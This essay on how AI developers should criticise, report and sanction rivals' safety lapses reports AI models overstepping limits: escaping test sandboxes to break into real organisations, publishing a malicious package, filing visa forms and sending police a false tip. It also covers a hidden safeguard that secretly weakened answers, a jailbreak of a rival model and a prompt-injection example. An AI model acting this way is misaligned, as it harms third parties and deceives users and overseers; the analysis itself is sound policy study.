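Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the lack of safety reporting for Grok 4 "reckless" and a break from "industry best practices followed by other major AI labs". *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Marks wondered which evaluations xAI had run, whether it had run them properly and whether the results called for extra safeguards. Outsiders could not answer these questions without a system card. Marks also pointed out that Grok 4 had been searching for Musk's views before answering political questions, which xAI had not documented.

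Boaz Barak of OpenAI called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible". He said he had been reluctant to post because he worked at a competitor (Al-Sibai, *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk’s “Reckless” and “Completely Irresponsible” Grok Scandal*).

Marks was careful to make the safer criticism, that xAI had departed from shared practice rather than broken a promise. xAI had not joined the voluntary commitments that several AI companies made at the White House in 2023. It had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in 2024, which included promises to disclose models' capabilities and be transparent about risk assessments, but these set no deadline for a system card. Shared practice was itself rather loose, as OpenAI and Google had both released models before publishing the accompanying system cards.

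Dan Hendrycks, a director of the Center for AI Safety who advises xAI, denied a claim that the company had done no safety testing. He said it had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but gave no details of the results. His reply would be a good answer to that claim, but it does not address the complaint that xAI had published nothing. A critic who knows only that a developer has not published a document should criticise that failure and ask whether the developer ran the tests.

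xAI's first response was about Grok's behaviour. It apologised for the antisemitic posts, said that it had found similar problems in Grok 4, changed the model's instructions and posted the details online. It did not answer Fortune's questions about a system card. Then, on August 20, six weeks after the release, it published a model card for Grok 4, with test results on subjects such as deception and dangerous knowledge of biology and chemistry. When it released Grok 4.1 that November, it published a model card at the same time. The criticism may have helped, but xAI might have been planning to publish anyway.

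xAI has since become part of Musk's company SpaceX, a merger that CNN (2026) reported in February. The rules have changed too. Now that SB 53 is in force, a large developer that waited six weeks could be breaking the law as well as departing from good practice.

### Can competitors be trusted as critics?

Barak insisted that his criticism was "not about competition", but readers cannot check his motives. Avon would face the same suspicion, just as large companies that support safety laws are accused of wanting to keep smaller rivals out.

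The suspicion is reasonable. *Gossip promotes cooperation only when it is pro-socially motivated* (Testori, Hemelrijk and Beersma, 2022) cites an experiment in which people lied about others twice as often when they were competing. In the paper's own computer simulation, agents started out cooperating about half the time and adjusted to what they experienced and heard. When partners met at random, cooperation was about the same with truthful gossip as with none, but gossip from agents who called every former partner uncooperative reduced it sharply. However, the agents believed everything they heard, which Avon's readers would not do.

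A rule that forbade competitors from criticising one another would be simple, but it would silence many of the people who know best what a proper assessment involves. A better rule would let them speak but reduce the harm from bias by requiring them to disclose their interest, make only claims that outsiders can verify, and hold their own partners to the same standard. The last requirement would also give readers a way to test their sincerity. *Punishment and Politicization in the International Human Rights Regime* (2021) reports that states are more likely to punish their partners than their adversaries for certain violations, so rivalry does not fully explain punishment among governments.

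Avon could meet the last condition by keeping a public list of every large developer's releases, including its own, that records whether each release's risk assessment appeared on time. Birch would then be one entry in a routine check that Avon makes whether or not the result suits it. Avon could still cheat by tracking only the norms it finds easy to follow, so it would help if somebody else chose which norms to track.

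### Critics with lapses of their own

The companies whose researchers criticised xAI have imperfect records too. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling very capable AI, wrote in 2024 that safety culture there had "taken a backseat". Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic later changed its Responsible Scaling Policy so that the company would no longer unilaterally hold off developing a model just because it did not yet know how to make the model safe. Someone might say that such companies have no standing to criticise anybody.

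A hypocrite's criticism can still be true. If xAI published no system card, that is true whoever mentions it. The philosopher R. Jay Wallace argues that hypocrisy violates equality, because hypocrites protect themselves from the disapproval they direct at others and so treat their own interests as more important than other people's.

Rule consequentialists can accept that this is a fault and still ask which rule about it would be best. A rule that only those with clean records may criticise would silence nearly everyone. In its Summer 2025 index, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, found that none of the major AI companies was adequately addressing the risks of advanced AI. A violator could also use the rule to disqualify any critic by finding an old mistake. A rule that anyone may criticise would be too permissive, because a company that skips its own assessments could distract attention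 from that by accusing others.

A better rule would let a company criticise another's breach if it is not committing the same breach and admits any similar past lapses. Marks came close to following this rule. He conceded that the release practices of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had problems, but argued that those companies at least did something to assess their models and document the findings. Under the rule, Avon could not excuse its own missing assessment by calling it less serious than Birch's.

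Admitting lapses may also make criticism more effective. In survey experiments for *The Diplomacy of Whataboutism and US Foreign Policy Attitudes*, Chow and Levin (2024) found that when a foreign government answered US criticism by accusing the United States of similar faults, Americans' approval of the US position and support for punitive action fell. If Avon has had a similar lapse, Birch will probably mention it. If Avon mentions it first, it should at least not seem to be hiding the lapse, though it may still lose some support.

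### What Avon should say

Birch's admission gives Avon enough proof to make an accusation, but only Avon has seen it. Avon should therefore begin with the facts that anyone can check. A suitable statement might read:

> Birch released its new model on 3 March. In the framework then in force, it had promised to publish a risk assessment on its website by the release date. We found none on 10 March, and Birch has since told us in writing that it did not carry one out. Our evidence is attached. We sell a competing model, and we published one of our own assessments nine days late last year.

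In the statement, Avon doesn't claim that Birch's model is dangerous, because nobody yet knows whether it is, or that Birch was trying to gain time, which is still a guess. If Avon promised to keep Birch's letter confidential, it should leave out the admission and rely on the rest. Either way, it should send Birch a draft first and allow a day or two for corrections.

Avon should publish the statement where it reports its own lapses, and make sure it reaches Birch's business customers and the other developers. The customers can put pressure on Birch, and the other developers may be deciding whether to skip an assessment themselves. Avon's sales team should not be involved, because a discount offer to Birch's customers in the same week would convince many readers that the statement was marketing.

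If Avon has made a mistake, for example because the letter concerned a different model and the assessment was on another page of Birch's website, it should retract the accusation at once and tell everyone who received it. It shouldn't wait for Birch to prove its innocence. If new evidence makes the violation too uncertain to justify an accusation, Avon should withdraw the accusation and keep only the facts it can still support.

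Suppose instead that Birch carries out and publishes the assessment. Avon's statement is still true, so Avon need not retract it, but it should stop repeating the criticism and add a dated note saying that Birch has now done what it promised. The note should be as prominent as the original statement. If Avon forgave Birch only in private, other companies would go on treating Birch as a violator and might think badly of Avon for working with it again.

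## Reporting violations to authorities, evaluators and other developers

Avon's public statement may embarrass Birch, but a lawsuit by California's Attorney General can force Birch to hand over documents. A report can also contain evidence that would be dangerous to publish. Suppose Avon's engineers find a way to make Birch's model give detailed help with a cyberattack. Attackers could use the method if Avon published it to prove its point. Sending it only to Birch and to officials lets them check the claim and fix the flaw first.

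### Deriving a reporting rule

Reports help authorities detect violations, and a company that expects somebody to report it has more reason to run its tests. But false reports waste investigators' time and put innocent companies under suspicion. Colleagues who fear that anything they say may end up in a report become less open with one another. Each copy of a sensitive report can also leak.

The earlier formula for public accusations needs one more term here: L, the loss of trust and secrecy that comes with any report, true or false. With G again the good that a true report does, C the extra harm that a false one does and *p* the probability that it is true, reporting is worthwhile when

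*p*G > (1 − *p*)C + L, or equivalently *p* > (C + L) / (C + G)

The table uses invented values, with C and L both set at 1.

| What the report is about | Good done if true (G) | Report if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|
| Grave danger to the public | 50 | 4% |
| Serious breach without immediate danger | 2 | 67% |
| Minor lapse | 0.5 | Never |

The loss of trust from reporting a minor lapse outweighs the good, even when the reporter is certain of the lapse. A grave danger is worth reporting even if it is probably a false alarm. In the middle row, the threshold for reporting is slightly below the 75% needed earlier for a public accusation. This seems right, since officials can check a confidential report before anyone else hears of it.

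Limits on investigators' time strengthen the case against a duty to report everything. Suppose officials can investigate 50 reports a year. If people must report only grave dangers, officials receive 40 reports, four of them true, and investigate them all. If people must report every lapse, officials receive 1,000 reports, including the same four. If they can't tell which reports matter, they investigate 5% of them at random and find one of the grave dangers about every five years. Real officials would sort reports better than chance, but people who must report everything also learn to write defensively, which makes sorting harder.

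One problem with the 4% threshold is that nearly anyone can imagine a 4% chance of disaster, so the rule should require specific facts as well as a frightening possibility. A teachable version might be: "If you have specific evidence of a grave danger, tell someone who can stop it. Raise other breaches with the violator first, and report them if they are serious, you have strong evidence and the violator does not fix them." The code would require the first kind of report but usually only permit the second.

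Even the duty about grave dangers has a limit for individuals. Hooker and Fletcher cap the total self-sacrifice that the duty to prevent disasters can require, and an employee who reports an employer may lose a career. Laws against retaliation reduce that sacrifice, so a code that includes them can reasonably require more of employees.

### Employees, rivals and violators

An employee of Birch may know that managers cancelled the tests, and why. That is probably better evidence than anyone outside the company has, but the employee also has the most to lose by giving it.

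Avon risks much less, but it sees only Birch's product, website and letters. Its reports should disclose its commercial interest, as its public criticism does, and separate what it observed from what it inferred. If Avon hires engineers who used to work for Birch, it shouldn't question them about Birch's secrets to build a case. An engineer who knows of a violation should report it directly to the authorities.

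Birch has the most complete evidence but usually the weakest motive to share it, so a rule that relies on violators to report themselves has to give them a reason to do so.

Outside evaluators often have access that rivals lack, and they have no competing product to sell. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported on how Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 behaved during a hacking exercise. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. A private evaluator, which depends on developers for work and access, might have found that report harder to publish.

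### Amazon's report about Anthropic

In June 2026, one company's report about another had drastic consequences. Amazon invests in Anthropic and also builds its own models. According to Fortune (2026), Amazon's researchers found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's new model, Fable 5, and obtained information that could help a cyberattack. Amazon promptly told Anthropic. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned the flaw to White House officials during a June 11 call about something else. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) describes a more deliberate step, in which Amazon called officials that night to share a report.

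eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington* recounts that the next afternoon, the White House gave Anthropic about 90 minutes to disable its newest models. A formal order then barred all foreign nationals from using them, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no way to check each user's nationality, so the models went offline.

Anthropic thought this was far out of proportion. In a statement quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions*, it said the demonstration it reviewed had identified a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. But in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source familiar with the administration's side said Anthropic had refused from the start to treat the flaw as a real issue.

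The flaw's seriousness is hard to judge from these accounts. But a company that reports a rival can't control what officials do next, especially when, as here, they already distrust the rival. A written report comparing the flaw with what other models allow would have given officials a better basis for a decision than a remark on a call. The company should also state whether it is alleging a dangerous flaw or a broken norm.

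### Channels in California

California's SB 53 protects employees who report their own employer. LegiScan's *Bill Text* defines a "covered employee" as one whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not retaliate against a covered employee for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a violation of the Act, or about a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the violation or danger exists. Large developers must also offer covered employees an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and show the reports to officers and directors every quarter, except those a report accuses.

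LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, a legal think tank's analysis, explains that California already protected employees of all kinds who report illegal conduct. Any Birch employee could therefore report that the company broke SB 53, but only a covered employee has protection when reporting a danger that breaks no law. LawAI also finds several gaps:

- Contractors and outside evaluators have no protection, although developers often rely on them for safety testing.
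- A catastrophic risk has to threaten more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A danger that would kill 49 people falls short.
- The state can fine an employer at most $10,000 for retaliating, which is trivial for a company with revenue above $500 million. The employee can also sue for damages.

A developer must report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The definition of an incident is narrow. It covers death or injury caused by stolen model weights or loss of control of a model, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer outside a test in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely.

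Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* links to a portal where members of the public, presumably including a rival's staff, can also report such incidents confidentially. The office must review developers' reports but only "may" review the public's. LawAI adds that the office lacks clear powers to make a company change its behaviour. Birch's skipping an assessment isn't an incident, so Avon should write to the Attorney General about it instead of using the portal. Only the Attorney General can sue for SB 53's penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

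### Channels elsewhere

The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, opened an encrypted whistleblower channel in November 2025. The channel accepts anonymous reports of suspected breaches from people connected to a model's provider through their work. A separate provision of the Act lets a company that builds products on another provider's model complain to the AI Office about that provider. Avon could file such a complaint only if it built something on Birch's model.

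Federal law in the United States offers less. LawAI found that no federal authority had established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect people who report dangers from AI. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 already allows individuals to disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer if their only purpose is to report a suspected violation of law.

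The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. That makes it a good place to warn other developers about an attack that might also work on their models. But the Forum is not a regulator and can't compel a member to open its records.

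| Channel | What it accepts | Can Avon use it about Birch? |
|---|---|---|
| Cal OES portal | Critical safety incidents | Yes, but the office need not review the report |
| California Attorney General | Violations of SB 53; covered employees' reports of catastrophic risk | Yes, by writing as any outsider could |
| EU AI Office whistleblower channel | Suspected breaches of the AI Act | Not as a mere competitor |
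| EU AI Office complaints | Breaches by the provider of a model one builds on | Only if Avon builds on Birch's model |
| Frontier Model Forum | Vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities | Yes, if Avon is a member, but only to warn |

### What Anthropic found after OpenAI's disclosure

A disclosure sometimes matters most to companies it doesn't name. *Frontier AI models escaped testing safeguards as Trump weighs regulations*, from Straight Arrow News, reports that on July 16, 2026, Hugging Face announced the attack on its systems without naming OpenAI, which confirmed its role five days later.

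That led Anthropic to check whether its models had done anything similar. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began checking on July 23, stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day, and by the next day had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs. Models that were supposed to attack fictional targets had broken into the systems of three real organisations. According to Anthropic's instructions, there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it on.

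In one incident, a model got into a database containing several hundred rows of real data. In another, a model uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. Anthropic notified the three organisations on July 27 and published its account on July 30. Neither of the two organisations it had reached had noticed anything. The earliest incidents dated from April, so they might never have been discovered without the search.

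Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published in September, describes a fourth break-in, from January, that the company's search had missed. Anthropic found it while collecting transcripts requested by METR, an independent evaluator. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. That an outsider's request led to the discovery is a reason to let someone else check a developer's account of itself.

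In October Anthropic disclosed a set of milder cases. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four groups: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, getting round a token or fee to reach data, and using link-shortening services to evade a limit on fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each agency, but didn't name the organisations publicly, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It was sensible to tell the authorities more than the public, but this leaves readers unable to check Anthropic's judgment that the cases had "minimal real-world impact".

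Cross (2026) writes in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* that the cases included 20 incomplete visa applications. In response, according to Cross, a White House task force told AI companies that immediate disclosure of unauthorised agent behaviour was "not optional".

### The Philadelphia police's complaint

Anthropic disclosed an incident involving its own model. On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The police website marked the tip as spam. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police knew nothing about it until Anthropic told them. The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable.

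Most of that delay came before Anthropic knew about the tip. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), the company discovered the tip on September 28 and alerted the police on October 7. Anthropic therefore took 72 days to detect the incident and nine more to report it. Nine days was slow, given that Anthropic had needed only three in July, but reporting faster would barely have changed the total.

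The false tip fell far short of a critical safety incident under SB 53. Even if it had been one, Anthropic would have met the 15-day deadline, which runs from discovery. This gives companies no reason to look for incidents, since they don't have to report any they never discover. A better rule would also require developers to search for incidents, or would start the 15 days when a reasonably careful developer would have noticed the incident.

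Blame can have the same perverse effect. Anthropic received bad publicity for incidents that it found and disclosed itself, while a developer that never searched its records would have received none. The police were right to complain, but fewer companies will disclose incidents if critics treat disclosure as harshly as concealment.

### Leniency for those who confess

Competition authorities face a similar problem with cartels, whose members secretly agree to fix prices. Since 1993 the US Department of Justice has promised not to prosecute the first member to confess, if it comes forward before an investigation begins and meets certain conditions. Each member then has to worry that another will confess first.

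The economist Nathan Miller estimated the effect in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (2009). Nobody can count undetected cartels, so Miller built a model of how cartels form and collapse and fitted it to those the department discovered over 20 years. If leniency works, discoveries should jump when it begins and later fall below their old level, because fewer cartels remain to be found. The data fit that pattern. Miller estimated that leniency raised the detection rate by 62% and lowered the formation rate by 59%. These figures depend on the model, and other changes in enforcement around 1993 could account for part of them.

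Later experiments had more mixed results. In *Fines, Leniency, and Rewards in Antitrust* (2012), Maria Bigoni and colleagues had people play a pricing game in a laboratory. Leniency deterred them from forming cartels, but the cartels that survived were more stable. When the experimenters also paid a reward for reporting, prices fell to the competitive level.

Unlike a cartel member, Birch has no partner that might confess first, because it skipped its assessment alone. But its employees, evaluators or rivals might report it. Suppose the full penalty is $1 million and Birch's managers see a 10% chance that somebody will report them. Their expected penalty for staying silent is $100,000, so they gain by confessing only if that would cost them less. If better protection for whistleblowers raises the chance to 50%, confessing is worthwhile at any cost below $500,000. Leniency therefore works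 better where other people can safely report, and it should shrink once one of them has.

SB 53 contains no leniency programme, but it ties the penalty to the severity of the violation, which leaves some room to reduce the fine for a prompt confession. Leniency should reduce only the fine. A developer that confesses to releasing an unassessed model must still assess it, and withdraw it if it proves dangerous. Repeat offenders should get less leniency, or a company could routinely skip tests and then confess.

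### What Avon should report

Avon should search its own records before it reports Birch. In its public statement, it admitted publishing an assessment nine days late. If SB 53 was in force at the time and covered that model, Avon may have broken the same law, and it should tell the Attorney General so in its letter about Birch or earlier. If the search turns up a critical safety incident, Avon must report it within 15 days of finding it, or within 24 hours if lives are at risk, even if the matter of Birch isn't settled. Avon should also notify anyone its models have harmed, even if no statute requires it.

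Birch's admission puts the probability of a violation well above the 67% threshold in the table. If Birch still hasn't assessed the model after Avon's letter and public statement, Avon should send the Attorney General the promise, the dated copy of the web page and Birch's reply. If Avon agreed to keep the reply confidential, it can suggest questions for the Attorney General to ask Birch instead of sending the reply.

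Avon should make a separate, faster report of the flaw that helps attackers. It should send Birch the method immediately and explain how much it helps an attacker and whether other models give the same help. If the danger is grave, Avon should tell a suitable authority at the same time. It can also use the Frontier Model Forum to warn developers whose models may share the flaw, but they can fix their models without knowing that Birch skipped its assessment.

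## Withholding help, access and business from a violator

While the Attorney General considers Avon's letter, Birch keeps selling its unassessed model and Avon keeps doing business with Birch. Birch's programmers write code with Avon's model, and Avon rents spare computing power to Birch. The two companies also share research projects, lend each other engineers and swap security findings. Some of Avon's staff find it odd to keep helping a company that Avon has publicly accused.

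Avon may withhold most help, access and business from Birch. Nobody owes a rival a new contract, and Hooker's anti-free-riding clause removes duties of kindness towards those who refuse to show the same restraint. But the clause is a weak justification for breaking contracts Avon has already signed, because Birch broke a promise to the public, not to Avon. Avon should let those contracts run until they expire or their terms let it leave. It should also make the decision alone, since agreeing with Cedar to refuse Birch could break competition law.

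### Who bears the loss

Withholding something from Birch puts pressure on it only if the loss falls on people who can change what Birch does, and often much of the loss falls on others.

| What Avon could withhold | Who loses, apart from Birch | Sensible rule |
|---|---|---|
| Access to Avon's models | Avon, and Birch's customers if Birch's products run on them | Withhold, with notice if products depend on the access |
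| Joint research on new products | Avon | Withhold |
| Joint research on safety | The public | Continue |
| Computing power and other supplies | Avon and Birch's customers | Don't renew the contract |
| Engineers on loan | The engineers, and the public if they work on safety | Recall them from product work only |
| Security warnings | Birch's users, and anyone attackers could harm through the model | Never withhold |

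Suppose Avon discovers that a hidden instruction on a web page can make Birch's model send a user's passwords to a stranger. If Avon keeps this to itself for a month, Birch's managers lose very little, because they don't know there is anything to fix. The harm falls on Birch's users, whose passwords are stolen even though they weren't the ones who broke a promise to provide a risk assessment.

The exemption for security warnings should have no exceptions. If companies could withhold warnings from violators, they would also withhold them from companies they merely suspected, and the suspects would probably stop sending warnings in return. The rule "always pass on a security warning" is also easy to teach and leaves little to argue about.

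Avon should also keep providing whatever Birch needs to comply. If Birch has been borrowing Avon's tests for dangerous biological knowledge, taking them away would delay the assessment Avon wants.

Anthropic made an exception of this kind when it cut off OpenAI's access to its Claude models on August 1, 2025. According to Crouse (2025), in *Claude API Controversy*, Anthropic had discovered that OpenAI's engineers were using its coding tool, Claude Code, to test GPT-5, and said this violated its terms of service. But The American Bazaar reports that Anthropic would still give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. A violator could describe almost any use of a model as an evaluation. OpenAI had been comparing the models' coding and writing as well as their safety, and called this "industry standard". To limit the exception to safety work, Avon might give Birch a separate account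 that only Birch's safety testers can use.

### How long to withhold

Tit-for-tat was a bad rule for safety testing because the public bore the risk whenever one company copied the other's lapse. It is a more reasonable rule for favours, where most of the loss falls on the two companies. Game theorists study it with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose each round whether to cooperate or defect. The table shows Avon's points first, then Birch's.

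| | Birch cooperates | Birch defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Avon cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Avon defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both companies play tit-for-tat and never make a mistake, they cooperate forever and average 3 points a round. If Avon defects once by accident, they take turns defecting from then on, as they took turns skipping tests in the earlier example. Each company alternates between scoring 5 and 0, for an average of 2.5 points a round.

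A further mistake can restore cooperation, but it can also leave both of them defecting every round for 1 point each. In the long run the four combinations in the table become equally common, so each player averages

(3 + 0 + 5 + 1) / 4 = 2.25

This is what they would get by tossing coins. The same happens at any error rate above zero, as long as both players have the same rate. Rarer mistakes only slow the decline.

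In 1992 the mathematical biologists Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund analysed a more forgiving strategy, generous tit-for-tat. It always answers cooperation with cooperation, but it also answers a defection with cooperation some of the time. The more often it forgives, the sooner a feud ends, but a player who forgives too often invites exploitation. Nowak and Sigmund's formula gives the highest safe probability of forgiving:

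g = min{1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)}

Here T is the score for defecting against a cooperator (5), R the score when both cooperate (3), P the score when both defect (1), and S the score for cooperating against a defector (0).

The part of the formula before the comma comes from asking whether Birch would gain by defecting once and then behaving well. It gains T − R = 2 points at once. In the next round Avon retaliates with probability 1 − g, which costs Birch R − S = 3 points. The defection doesn't pay if

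2 < 3(1 − g), or equivalently g < 1/3

The other part asks whether Birch would gain by defecting every time. It would then score 5 whenever Avon forgave it and 1 whenever Avon did not, compared with a steady 3 for cooperating. Constant defection doesn't pay if

5g + 1(1 − g) < 3, or equivalently g < 1/2

Avon has to satisfy both conditions, so it should forgive slightly fewer than one defection in three. At exactly one in three, Birch breaks even by defecting once. Each mistake then sets off about two retaliations on average before cooperation resumes. If both companies play this way and each errs in 1% of rounds, they average about 2.97 points, compared with 2.25 under strict tit-for-tat.

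Avon has to forgive violations at random. If it ignored every third one, Birch could predict which violations would go unpunished and exploit that.

### A few unequal companies

Avon should not adopt the figure of one in three, because several assumptions behind it fail for AI developers.

In the game, both players have the same payoffs and can deal only with each other. Suppose instead that Birch can get nearly the same coding model from Cedar, so that Avon's refusal takes away only 1 point instead of 3. Birch then gains 2 points by defecting and loses at most 1, so Avon can't deter it even by never forgiving. A small developer that withholds its business from a much larger one is in Avon's position.

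The calculation also assumes that the next round matters as much as this one. If Birch's managers give the next round less than two-thirds the weight of this one, Birch gains overall from a single defection, even against strict tit-for-tat. This is a realistic worry because some managers in the industry expect the next model or two to decide who wins.

Mistakes in the game are random, whereas a company judging a competitor tends to err in its own favour. The scores also leave out effects on the public, so two developers that overlook each other's missing assessments would count as cooperating.

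As in the game, strict retaliation between companies turns small misunderstandings into long feuds, and some forgiveness is safe when a violator loses more than it gains from the violation. Companies can also forgive more intelligently than the players, who can't talk to each other and have to forgive at random. Avon can ask Birch what happened, overlook a first breach that Birch explains and repairs, and save its refusals for other breaches.

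For the current breach, Avon might tell Birch that it will withhold early access to its next model and pause their product research until Birch publishes the missing assessment. Avon should also set a date to review the decision, perhaps three months away, because a temporary refusal can easily become permanent if nobody remembers to end it.

### The publicity condition

Avon could withhold help without telling Birch. It might leave Birch's account open but have its model give Birch's programmers worse code. Birch would waste weeks on bugs and would not look for another supplier, because it would not know it needed one.

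The publicity condition rules this policy out if it works only while people don't know about it. Not every consequentialist accepts the condition. Henry Sidgwick, the nineteenth-century utilitarian, thought an act could sometimes be right only if the agent kept it secret. Rule consequentialists have a reason to disagree, because they test a code by supposing that nearly everyone knows what it permits and changes their behaviour accordingly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the results of this knowledge "expectation effects".

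The condition applies to rules, so it does not require people to announce every action. A restaurant inspector can arrive without warning under a rule that every restaurant knows about, and knowing the rule makes restaurants keep their kitchens cleaner. But if everybody knew that AI developers secretly weakened their models' answers to people they distrusted, any user who got a poor answer would have to wonder whether the developer had weakened it deliberately.

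### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic tried something close to this with Claude Fable 5, which it released on June 9, 2026. When Fable 5 detected a risky request about cybersecurity or biology, it openly passed the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. If a request was about building frontier AI models, Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would make it less effective by altering the request, steering the model's internal activity or slightly adjusting its weights. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, quotes the original system card, in which Anthropic said that these safeguards would "not be visible to the user".

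Anthropic's examples were building the systems that prepare and run large training jobs, and designing AI chips. According to a passage Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic estimated that the measure would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

Anthropic presented the measure as a safeguard rather than a penalty. In the current version of its *System Card* (2026), the company still says it worries about speeding up other developers who may build equally dangerous models "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". It adds that its terms of service already forbid using Claude to develop competing models, but that automatic enforcement "avoids accelerating the actors most willing to violate these terms". Elsewhere it calls the measures "competitive use safeguards", which suggests that safety was not the only motive.

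The measure was aimed partly at rule-breakers, but it was triggered by the subject of a request, so it also affected people whom nobody had accused of anything. A university researcher studying how to train models more cheaply could get weakened answers without having broken the terms of service or a safety norm. Breaking Anthropic's terms doesn't always mean breaking a safety norm either, since a company could use Claude to build a competing model in violation of those terms and still test the model thoroughly.

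### The critics and the reversal

*Anthropic accused of 'secret sabotage' as Claude Fable 5 silently limits capabilities* (Goldman, 2026) reports fierce criticism from open-source researchers, from people who usually side with Anthropic on safety, and from a former employee, Behnam Neyshabur. Neyshabur complained that the model would limit its help with the AI part of research into cancer or Alzheimer's disease. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said that the policy strengthened the argument that AI safety is an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic was still using its best model for its own frontier research, so the frontier would keep advancing while the imbalance of power grew.

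Lambert objected mainly to deception. He accepted that Anthropic was entitled to restrict its model, and found the open restrictions on cybersecurity and biology annoying but consistent. But he called a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying its user "categorically misaligned". He also asked why Anthropic had not used the same kind of visible filter for AI research.

Anthropic answered and apologized within two days, and Willison (2026) reproduces the answer in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. Anthropic said that people can probe a visible safeguard to find out what triggers it, so it has to be robust, which takes time. With an invisible safeguard, the company could target requests more narrowly and release the model sooner, with very few false alarms. It now called this "the wrong tradeoff". It would visibly send flagged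 requests to Opus 4.8, and programmers who connect to the model directly would get a refusal with a reason.

This openness burdens innocent users. Anthropic warned that keeping the visible safeguard hard to evade would wrongly flag more requests until it improved its filters, though it gave no figure. It invited users to report mistakes and set up an appeal form. Mowshowitz quotes one user, possibly joking, who said that Fable 5 would help with research into how models work as long as the request kept mentioning safety and never used the word "improve". If harmless researchers can get past the safeguard with tricks like that, so can others.

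### Why the hidden version was worse

Anthropic's original choice was defensible if we judge each request separately. It affected very few people, and most of them would probably have preferred a slightly weaker answer from Fable 5 to an answer from an older model.

Mowshowitz, who thinks Anthropic has a legitimate interest in denying its rivals this help, explains why the choice was wrong anyway. The people who worry about hidden interference can greatly outnumber those who experience it. He imagines users worrying about 3% of queries, and compares this with openly downgrading 0.3% of them, ten times as many as Anthropic had planned to weaken secretly. Out of a million requests, the hidden policy would then weaken 300 answers and cast doubt on 30,000, whereas the open one would downgrade 3,000. If a weakened answer and a downgraded one each do 1 unit of harm, and a doubtful answer does *w*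 units, the hidden policy is worse when

300 + 30,000*w* > 3,000, or equivalently *w* > 0.09

A doubtful answer needs to do only about a tenth as much harm as a downgraded one. Nobody has measured *w*, and Mowshowitz's percentages are illustrations, but the doubt certainly harms some users. For example, a safety researcher whose experiment fails would not know whether the idea was bad or the model had given downgraded answers.

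The doubt has also lasted. In late November, more than five months after the reversal, Levytam (2026) reported in *Anthropic Denies Training Claude to Sabotage Users' Work* that Anthropic was again explaining that it had removed the hidden safeguards in June. The company attributed some of the recent complaints to an overcautious model.

Anthropic disclosed its rule in the model's documentation, in one paragraph of a 319-page document, although Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* says that it had not. That paragraph might satisfy a very weak version of the publicity condition, but it fails the version that matters to rule consequentialists, who ask what would happen if nearly everyone knew and accepted the rule. Many of the people affected found out within hours, and Anthropic abandoned the rule within two days.

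Mowshowitz also notes that, in the same system card, Anthropic assesses the risk that its model might undermine research at other AI developers of its own accord. If developers sometimes deliberately made their models do this, it would be harder to recognise when a model was doing it of its own accord.

### What an open refusal requires

To refuse a known violator openly, Anthropic would have had to identify the customer and tell it which term or safety norm it had broken and on what evidence. Anthropic would then have refused the relevant requests outright, left everyone else's access alone, and explained how to appeal and what would restore access. Users can see the fallback to Opus 4.8 and appeal against it, but it is not directed at violators, because it depends on what users ask rather than on their past conduct.

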